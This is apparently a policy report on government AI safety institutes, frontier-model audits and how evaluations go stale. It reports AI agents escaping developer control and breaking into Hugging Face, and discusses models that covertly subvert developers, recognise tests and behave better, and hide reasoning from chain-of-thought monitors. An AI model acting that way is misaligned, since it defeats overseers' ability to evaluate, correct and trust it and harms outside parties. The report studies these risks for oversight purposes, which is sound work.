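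In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume in a letter included in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He argued that the centre's reports had warned businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also pointed to an executive order of 2 June that directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. The order let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Classifying a test can protect dangerous details, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the test's quality.

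The centre also played a peripheral part when the government did act, according to Transformer. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the controls took effect, but a handful of officials and business leaders with access to the president argued over the outcome. Transformer adds that the companies' safety documents for these models list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. That comparison may be unfair, because CAISI could have reported its findings privately.

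### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who would not give their names. The White House didn't answer specific questions about it.

Critics fear that political appointees could change or suppress a finding that embarrasses the AI industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, adds that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security issue. Officials can then make decisions in secret, and may neglect risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

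Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence, and perhaps money. The dispute over Mythos gives this view some support. The centre had the expertise, but no one with power was obliged to listen to it, so direct access to decision-makers might have helped.

The centre already had little independence from the White House, though. It formally belonged to Commerce when the White House removed Burns and when the administration stopped publication. Moving closer to the White House therefore gives up less protection than it would for an agency with its own legal basis. But an informal arrangement provides no budget or right to be heard, and the next adviser can end it without any formal process.

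The president's new Super Intelligence Force will be an early test of whether the centre's proximity to power gives it influence. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the force has 120 days to advise him on AI risks and on standards for advanced models. Its chair and three vice-chairs come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department. If the centre's test results shape that advice, they will support the optimists' view. Publishing an unwelcome result would be better evidence, because it would show that the centre had also kept some independence.

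### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office is the only one of the three with legal power over developers. It had to rely on informal cooperation until 2 August 2026, when the enforcement powers in the AI Act took effect. Christoph explains how they escalate:

- Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and information, including technical documentation and summaries of training data.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient or if its scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. The developer has to provide access, which can include source code.
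- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.
- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

The office can also settle a case through what the Act calls a structured dialogue. The developer offers measures to address a risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. This takes fewer staff than a contested evaluation, but those staff still have to know whether the measures would work.

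The safety unit that would do most of the technical work is small. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had more than 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the number at 36 just before the enforcement powers took effect. Cybersecurity expertise qualifies staff to judge whether a company protects its model weights from theft, but not whether a model has hidden objectives.

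A panel of 60 independent experts can warn the office about a model, and the office can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the panel first met shortly before August.

The panel gives the office access to people who would not take a job in Brussels. If each of its 60 members gave 20 days a year, which is only an assumption, the panel would contribute 1,200 days, or the work of about five and a half full-time staff. Some of the best-qualified outsiders may have worked for the companies under examination and would have to stay out of cases involving those companies.

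The office used its new powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set, on security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

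Most of the companies therefore got a request that a lawyer could handle. Judging an answer about safety testing takes a specialist, but checking whether a company has published a summary does not. According to The New Indian Express article *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Brussels was claiming by October that the rules had made companies hand over information, but a Commission spokesman would not give details.

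Legal powers also don't guarantee quick access. The same article reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos after the American export controls, and an unnamed EU official admitted this could happen again. The Commission can fine Anthropic for refusing access, but it can't overrule a US government order.

The law's scope is also disputed. Four members of the European Parliament argue that it doesn't cover research, testing and development, the stages in which several AI agents escaped their developers' control in 2026. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. That would let it respond to an incident, but would give it a much weaker basis for inspecting a model before one happens.

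### Why governments struggle to hire

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruitment. Technical staff at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, five times UK AISI's usual maximum and eight times the highest salary in the EU postings that Transformer examined. CAISI's whole appropriation would cover ten people at that salary. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that the experts needed for testing and evaluation are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in the private sector.

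But pay does not explain the difference in hiring between London and Brussels very well. British income tax and national insurance take about £56,000 of a £145,000 salary, leaving £89,000 (roughly $119,000). EU officials pay little tax, so the top EU salary of $120,000 may be worth almost as much. UK AISI nevertheless had about 90 technical staff less than two years after its launch, while the EU office was struggling to fill senior posts.

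Nationality rules probably matter more. The EU office can hire only EU citizens and faces informal pressure to balance its hires across the 27 member states. UK AISI can consider people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small. Many of these people move to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer cities with more AI companies than Brussels has.

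Security clearance also hinders hiring for classified work, such as the American tests of cyber capabilities. Checks can take months and usually exclude foreigners, who make up a large part of the AI workforce.

EU recruitment takes several months even for eligible candidates, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said that some had taken other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty in September 2025. By August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor whose field is formal verification.

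### What governments have tried

The British remedy was to exempt UK AISI from much of the usual bureaucracy. It can pay more than a typical civil service job, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, describes the model as a start-up within government. UK AISI has by far the largest technical team of the three, partly because of these exemptions and partly because it began with more than twice the EU office's money. It also has no law to enforce, so its researchers can spend their time on research.

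UK AISI also attracts people who want to serve for a few years and then leave. Some gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages for what they call a "tour of duty", and Kratsios wants the American centre to recruit in the same way. These recruits bring recent experience of frontier models into government, but it goes out of date. Those who hope to return to a company soon also have a reason not to offend it. Hogarth dealt with part of this problem by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined, but it is harder to write a rule about staff's hopes of a future job than about when they must sell their shares.

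The American centre made the same kind of appointment when it hired Burns from Anthropic, and the White House reversed it within four days. Researchers at other companies will have noticed, especially those whose employers have quarrelled with the administration. The bill to establish the centre in law might attract more applicants than a modest pay rise would, because it would make the job more secure.

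Recruitment in Brussels has improved slowly. The office had more than 125 staff in September 2025 and planned to reach 160 by the end of the year by adding 35. In mid-2026 Virkkunen gave the total as "more than 140", so the net gain was probably less than half of what the office had planned. (The New Indian Express gave about 125 in October 2026, which looks like the old figure.) The Commission is now advertising contract posts in the safety and compliance units. The two units have 71 people between them, and about 40 more posts should open in 2027. Filling all of those would bring the units to 111 people, well short of the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommended.

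Smaller countries may find it cheaper to borrow expertise. The New York Times reports that Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, and that Australia opened its centre in 2026, the year after Leung visited to meet government leaders. Burnham's offer to share UK AISI's expertise could spare some of these institutes from competing for the same few specialists, but UK AISI's testers would then have less time for British work.

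### Staff without powers, or powers without staff

UK AISI has so far achieved more with its staff than the EU AI Office has with its powers. Developers have repaired safeguards after UK AISI's testers broke them, and the institute's warning helped put AI on the agenda of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. The EU office has sent requests and received some replies.

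The comparison is uneven because UK AISI has existed since November 2023 and the EU's powers only since August 2026. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first case within months of the main obligations taking effect, but issued no fines in the first year, even though it had more staff for that work than for the AI Act and years of experience in competition law. A lack of fines by the end of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the AI Act has failed.

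A regulator with the power to demand test results and punish false ones also needs fewer staff, because it doesn't have to run every test itself. It needs enough specialists to recognise a bad answer, far fewer than it would need to repeat the tests. The EU office may have enough for one or two difficult cases at a time, but probably not for every major developer at once.

UK AISI's achievements have a different weakness, which is that they all depend on somebody else agreeing to act. If its testers found that a model had a concealed aim the week before its release, they could tell the developer and the Prime Minister, but UK AISI could not stop the release, and neither could any law written for that purpose.

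The most drastic government interventions of 2026 came from the White House, which blocked two models and delayed a third. It had general legal powers and largely bypassed its own specialists. The export controls, which were meant to improve security, show that a government can act within hours, but they also delayed the EU's independent testing of Mythos for months. A better-informed government might have exempted foreign testing institutes.

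British politicians are now discussing whether to give UK AISI a legal basis. The government opposed binding powers in October 2025, when a minister asked about them in the House of Lords replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that speakers at an event in Parliament in September 2026 called for the institute to be put on a statutory footing. ITPro's *Reports* quotes a later Reuters interview in which AI minister Kanishka Narayan said he would consider regulation to force testing before deployment if it became necessary.

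The main argument against giving an institute powers is that companies may talk less freely to an inspector than to a fellow researcher. A developer that now shows UK AISI an unfinished safeguard might communicate through lawyers instead. Parliament could reduce this risk by guaranteeing the institute access to models and the right to publish, and giving a separate regulator the job of imposing penalties. Developers might still hold back because a bad finding could reach the regulator, but they already work with the institute knowing that one could reach the Prime Minister.

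## Independent auditors and their access to companies' models

Private organisations also audit AI models, usually under an agreement with the company that built them. The auditor sees material that the company keeps from everyone else and publishes a conclusion about it.

### What developers disclose without an audit

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades AI companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition had new questions and graded some companies for the first time. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after people start using a model.

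A company can get a high score for answering questions even if its answers are false. Some secrecy is also reasonable. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors or competitors. An outsider who can read this material can at least report whether it supports the company's claims.

### How an audit works

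In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to an audit by Apollo Research, an organisation that specialises in studying deception by AI systems. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, who quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months.

An audit begins with a claim. "Our models are safe" is too vague to check, so Apollo will examine four narrower claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developer's intentions:

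- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring subversion out.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

The two sides then agree on the audit's scope, meaning the models, risks and dates it covers. Apollo will get selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training). It matters who selects the models, because a company could leave out the one that misbehaved. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting auditors widen the scope as they learn more.

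Checking each claim requires different access. An auditor checking the first has to see the training data and what the training rewarded. Checking the third requires records of how models behaved inside the company. Nobody could check either claim by talking to the public version of ChatGPT. Apollo will also see OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and can question the researchers.

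During testing, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, run their own and compare the results with internal records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down beforehand which results would count as a failure, so that nobody can change the threshold later. For the fourth claim, suppose an auditor inserts 60 examples of subversive reasoning into the material that OpenAI's monitoring system checks, and the system catches 57. That is 95%, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 86% and 99%. It could also be much lower for reasoning that doesn't resemble the examples. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research describes this general difficulty in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

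The auditor then drafts a report that states the scope, the conclusions, the reasoning and anything the company refused to show. The company can correct factual errors. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

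This rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but an employee's account may be the only early sign of a problem that left no written record. Some staff may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Interviews will be less useful if the remaining staff believe this too, whether or not it is true.

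Finally, someone has to make sure the company fixes the problems an auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair. A private auditor can recommend fixes and check them later, but cannot order them.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same reassuring conclusion after very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

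| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals; samples of training data and logs; safety cases; incident records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
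| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; all relevant staff, decisions and records; continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections of buildings and chips | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

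At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for anything it can't test. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor could add that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rules. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. At AAL-4 the auditor assumes that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat, as inspectors would have to under an arms control treaty.

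Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and, as a near-term goal, AAL-2 for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. If large investments began soon, they thought AAL-3 would possibly be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. At the $350,000 per person that IFP assumed for government staff, the estimated cost of an AAL-1 audit would cover about 38 to 75 person-weeks, a range that includes the 40 person-weeks used in the earlier illustration of how many auditors the field needs.

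Apollo's work at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and access. However, it covers only subversion, so it can't show whether OpenAI protects its weights from theft or would notice a customer planning an attack.

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. The public chatbot may be well protected while staff use a more capable model with wider permissions. A company may also protect its public service but fail to secure its model weights, and a thief who took the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards. This is a realistic worry, since at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen. Components that are safe on their own can also cause harm together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent that splits a harmful job into innocent-looking steps.

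Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess whole companies, including their chips, their decision-making and the models they use only internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, to make a similar argument. The behaviour arose so early in development that no test of a finished model could have caught it. Apollo has a commercial interest in this argument because it provides embedded evaluation, but the order of events supports it.

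### Protecting the company's secrets

An auditor with deep access could accidentally leak a training method to a competitor, or have a laptop containing the model's weights stolen. Brundage and colleagues borrow several safeguards from other industries. Auditors can work on the company's premises, on monitored computers that the company owns, and divide the work so that nobody sees everything. They can also examine sensitive files in a "clean room", an isolated environment that companies already use when negotiating mergers. Contracts and professional penalties cover the remaining risks.

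Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its next model to answer them, which would make the test worthless. Companies should therefore promise not to read, keep or train on the questions without permission. Auditors can add an unusual marker phrase to their test material and later check whether a new model has learned it.

Software can protect both the developer and the evaluator. OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, worked with Anthropic and UK AISI on a test that ran inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a chip. The enclave prevented the evaluator from copying the model and the developer from seeing the evaluation. So far this has worked only on small systems that customers don't use.

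In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the auditor METR company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its researchers to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most shaped METR's conclusions about risk.

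In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speedup would show competitors how to go faster. This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but a much weaker one to keep them from a second auditor bound by the same confidentiality rules, who could check whether the evidence supports METR's estimate. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration for disputes about redactions, so that the company doesn't have the final decision.

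### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Developers currently choose their own auditors, which gives an auditor a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's legislature, says evaluators told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

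METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its evaluations, which makes it less financially dependent on the companies whose models it evaluates. But those companies give it access to their models and free use of them, including for its own research and engineering, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR also still needs the companies to keep inviting it to do evaluations.

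Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. That limit would be hard to meet in frontier AI. An auditor with six frontier developers as clients, all paying the same, would get 16.7% of its fees from each. It would need seven clients to get below 15% and ten to reach 10%, and there may not be ten suitable companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold could be higher for AI, or that auditors could also take on clients that aren't frontier developers.

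Owning company shares gives an auditor a more personal conflict of interest. Many people who understand frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and some still own shares. If an auditor holds $2 million in shares and an unfavorable finding would lower the share price by 10%, publishing it would cost the auditor $200,000, which is more than the usual maximum annual salary at UK AISI.

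Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would apply that rule strictly only to lead auditors and require everyone else to disclose their holdings, because a total ban might leave too few qualified people. This compromise is reasonable when a shareholder does a narrow technical job, such as checking one set of results, but it would be a poor one if the shareholder were the only person on the team who understood the model.

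Auditors should also disclose financial ties to competitors of the companies they audit. Anthropic is an investor in Goodfire, which will study the internals of OpenAI's models during training. Goodfire has no obvious reason to flatter OpenAI, but OpenAI could cite the investment to dismiss an unwelcome finding. The arrangement is closer to consulting than to auditing because, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish what it discovers.

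Auditors have been ruined before by consulting for companies they also audited. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the example of Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They also warn about assessors who later take jobs at companies they have assessed. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period between the two jobs. In a field this small, a two-year ban would keep some of the best people out of auditing, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent company employees work as subcontractors with a limited role.

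*Frontier AI Auditing* has several authors who work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would get more work if companies followed the paper's advice. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute after leaving OpenAI. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute's donors include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. These interests are a reason to be careful with the paper's case for more audits, but much less of a reason to doubt its rules on independence, which would mostly restrict the auditors.

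### The clearinghouse proposal

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that Congress create a clearinghouse so that AI companies don't pay their auditors directly. The clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms that met minimum standards, collect fees from AI companies that opted in, and assign an accredited auditor to each audit. A developer would still pay for its audits but could no longer choose a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.

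Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, compares the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has also endorsed the idea of paying evaluators from a common pool.

The best evidence for assigning auditors comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then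 cut their pollution. The experiment can't separate the effect of the assignment from that of the repeated measurements. It would also be harder to repeat measurements of a model's hidden objectives than of factory smoke.

One weakness of the proposal is that joining would be voluntary. A company with something to hide could stay out, and those that joined would be paying for a stricter audit than their competitors got. Customers or insurers might push companies to join, but a legal requirement would work better.

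Political pressure is another danger. The proposal leaves the audits to private firms under federal oversight because, it argues, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But whoever controls the clearinghouse would decide which firms get work. The White House removed a director of the government's own AI testing centre after four days, so it could presumably pressure a clearinghouse too.

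The small pool of experts also makes neutral assignment less meaningful. If only two firms in the country can audit a model for deception, the developer has a fair idea of which one it will get. Assigning a different auditor every time would waste what the last one had learned about the company's systems. A clearinghouse could keep the same auditor at a company for two or three years and then replace it, but it would need several qualified firms in each specialty.

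Audits can start sooner when companies pay for them. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators about nine weeks after its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring evaluators in, while a clearinghouse has to wait for Congress. A company can also pick the specialists who suit its problem, and may speak more openly to people it has chosen. These benefits don't remove the conflict of interest, and the same evaluators could do the same work if a common fund paid them.

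Brundage and colleagues consider several other payers without choosing one. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they would have trouble pricing a catastrophe that has never happened, so they are better suited to paying for audits of ordinary business failures. The paper also recommends a separate body to audit the auditors, whoever pays them. This body would repeat some audits with the same access and withdraw accreditation from firms that did poor work.

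### What laws require and companies promise

By December 2026, companies had promised far more auditing of frontier models than any law required:

| Measure | Kind | What it provides for | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code under a binding law | Independent evaluations of models that could pose systemic risks | In use, but not every developer has signed |
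| Illinois SB 315 | State legislation | Annual audits | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State law | Standards for organisations that verify AI systems | Signed in September 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | State law | A public register of AI auditors | Signed in September 2026 |
| Anthropic's pledge | Promise | Evaluators with access like an employee's | METR's team began in October |
| OpenAI's pledge | Promise | The same | Four narrower agreements signed in November |
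| White House accord | Promise by six companies | An external auditor and a board committee at each company | Auditors due by 31 December; committees to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require audits of how developers test their models. But the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show more easily that they comply with the Act, requires signatories to give external evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks (Fortune, 2026). Brundage and colleagues note that signatories must get an independent evaluation only if they can find a qualified evaluator. As of January 2026, Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code.

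California's two laws regulate auditors but leave open whether developers must give them access. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts, who were due to report in November, whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful systems and whether the state should define an adequate audit. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law.

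Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. thezvi welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because OpenAI grants only the access each evaluation needs. An evaluator with employee-level access could look around and find problems the contract didn't anticipate. OpenAI links the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's promise.

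Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed that one-page accord on 29 September. Each agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord is not a law and does not set a common auditor or a single testing method.

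CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies set deadlines later, agreeing on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by 31 January 2027. Each committee consists of a company's own directors, so the accord creates no joint oversight board for the industry.

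Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the president's Super Intelligence Force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials can still verify compliance and enforce it. MeriTalk reports that he pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws mostly help after someone has been harmed, and they don't give auditors the right to see a model before its release.

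People who want better audits disagree about whether the law should require them. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements would prevent companies from testing models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law. Both can be right, because a mandate may lead companies that would otherwise refuse an audit to do more and willing companies to do less. A law that specified the assurance level and let auditors widen the scope would at least raise the minimum.

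### Whether there are enough auditors

NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, has called the supply of qualified auditors and other testers "the linchpin for robust evaluations". Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government-backed institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20.

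Apollo's team of six at OpenAI would therefore be 30% to 40% of Apollo's January staff. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If each of the accord's six signatories had four outside teams of six people, they would need 144 auditors in total, more than twice the combined January staff of METR and Apollo. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more people, and Anthropic is already working with Accenture. These firms' staff can check records and procedures, but they would need specialists to judge whether a model was hiding something. Even specialists can fail at that, as one of the four teams did in the 2025 auditing game.

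Audits of AI systems other than frontier models have also run into delays. BSI, Britain's national standards body, launched an assessment for high-risk biometric systems in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI could offer only a pilot because it was still waiting for the official status it needs to issue certificates under the EU's AI Act. The EU has moved the deadline for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027. BSI's wait suggests that accreditation can take longer than legislators expect.

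Accreditation for frontier auditors has barely begun. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further qualifications in areas such as biosecurity. They also propose extra training for university researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the income. They want limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. Without it, a small non-profit might avoid auditing the most dangerous models, because it could not survive a lawsuit from a developer whose share price fell after a critical report.

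Financial auditing shows that a mandate alone doesn't produce good audits. Enron had an auditor, as the law required. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to set standards, inspect auditors and punish bad work. The board's inspectors still found that in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors deliberately pick many risky cases, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Even so, these failures occurred in a long-established profession with agreed rules and many thousands of trained staff, advantages that AI auditing doesn't have yet.

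The binding requirements on frontier developers do not yet demand more auditing than the available auditors can supply. The EU's code excuses companies that can't find an evaluator, and Illinois gives companies until 2028. The accord, however, gave its signatories three months. They will probably all meet that deadline, because the accord doesn't define a qualified auditor or set an assurance level, and a few weeks of shallow testing can satisfy it. A shortage of auditors would therefore lead to weaker audits. Outsiders could recognise these only if each report stated how long the auditors had worked and what the company had let them see.

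## How risk-detection methods are kept up to date

An auditor with plenty of time and full access can still miss a danger by using an outdated test. Models may have become too capable for the test or learned to recognise it, the test may contain mistakes, or the signal it depends on may have weakened.

### How tests go stale

One of the best-known measures of AI ability is METR's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives a model the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t hours, the model's chance of completing it is roughly

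P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and b measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

This works as long as the suite contains many tasks the model can't do. Suppose the longest tasks take 16 hours, there are 20 of them, and a model completes 14. With b = 1, its horizon is 37 hours. But with so few tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, which puts the horizon between 14 and 117 hours. Real estimates became about as imprecise. In April 2026, Understanding AI gave a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

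METR had already tried to stay ahead by enlarging its task suite. In January, its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced that the suite had grown from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more had risen from 14 to 31. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering that winter, described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The enlarged suite had lasted a little over three months, whereas IFP had assumed that CAISI's evaluations would last for years.

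Mistakes in a test can go unnoticed for a long time. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, each with automatic checks for the model's code. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after software developers had screened the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had checks that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 82 of the 500 problems, so a model could lose up to 16 percentage points for correct work. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. OpenAI has also found faults in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

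METR has found errors in its own work too. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake in its curve fitting. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggested that correcting for uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks could lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, although METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%.

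Evaluation awareness is harder to fix, because even a perfectly designed test fails if the model behaves well only when it notices the test. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Those figures are old for this field. METR now reports that AI systems typically recognize when they are being tested, can deliberately behave better, and do so.

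A model's chain of thought can become less useful for detecting risks. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought had become harder to monitor. If 90% of harmful plans show up in a model's written reasoning and a monitor catches 95% of those, it misses 14.5% of all harmful plans. If only 60% show up, the same monitor misses 43%, even though it still catches 95% of the plans that the model writes down.

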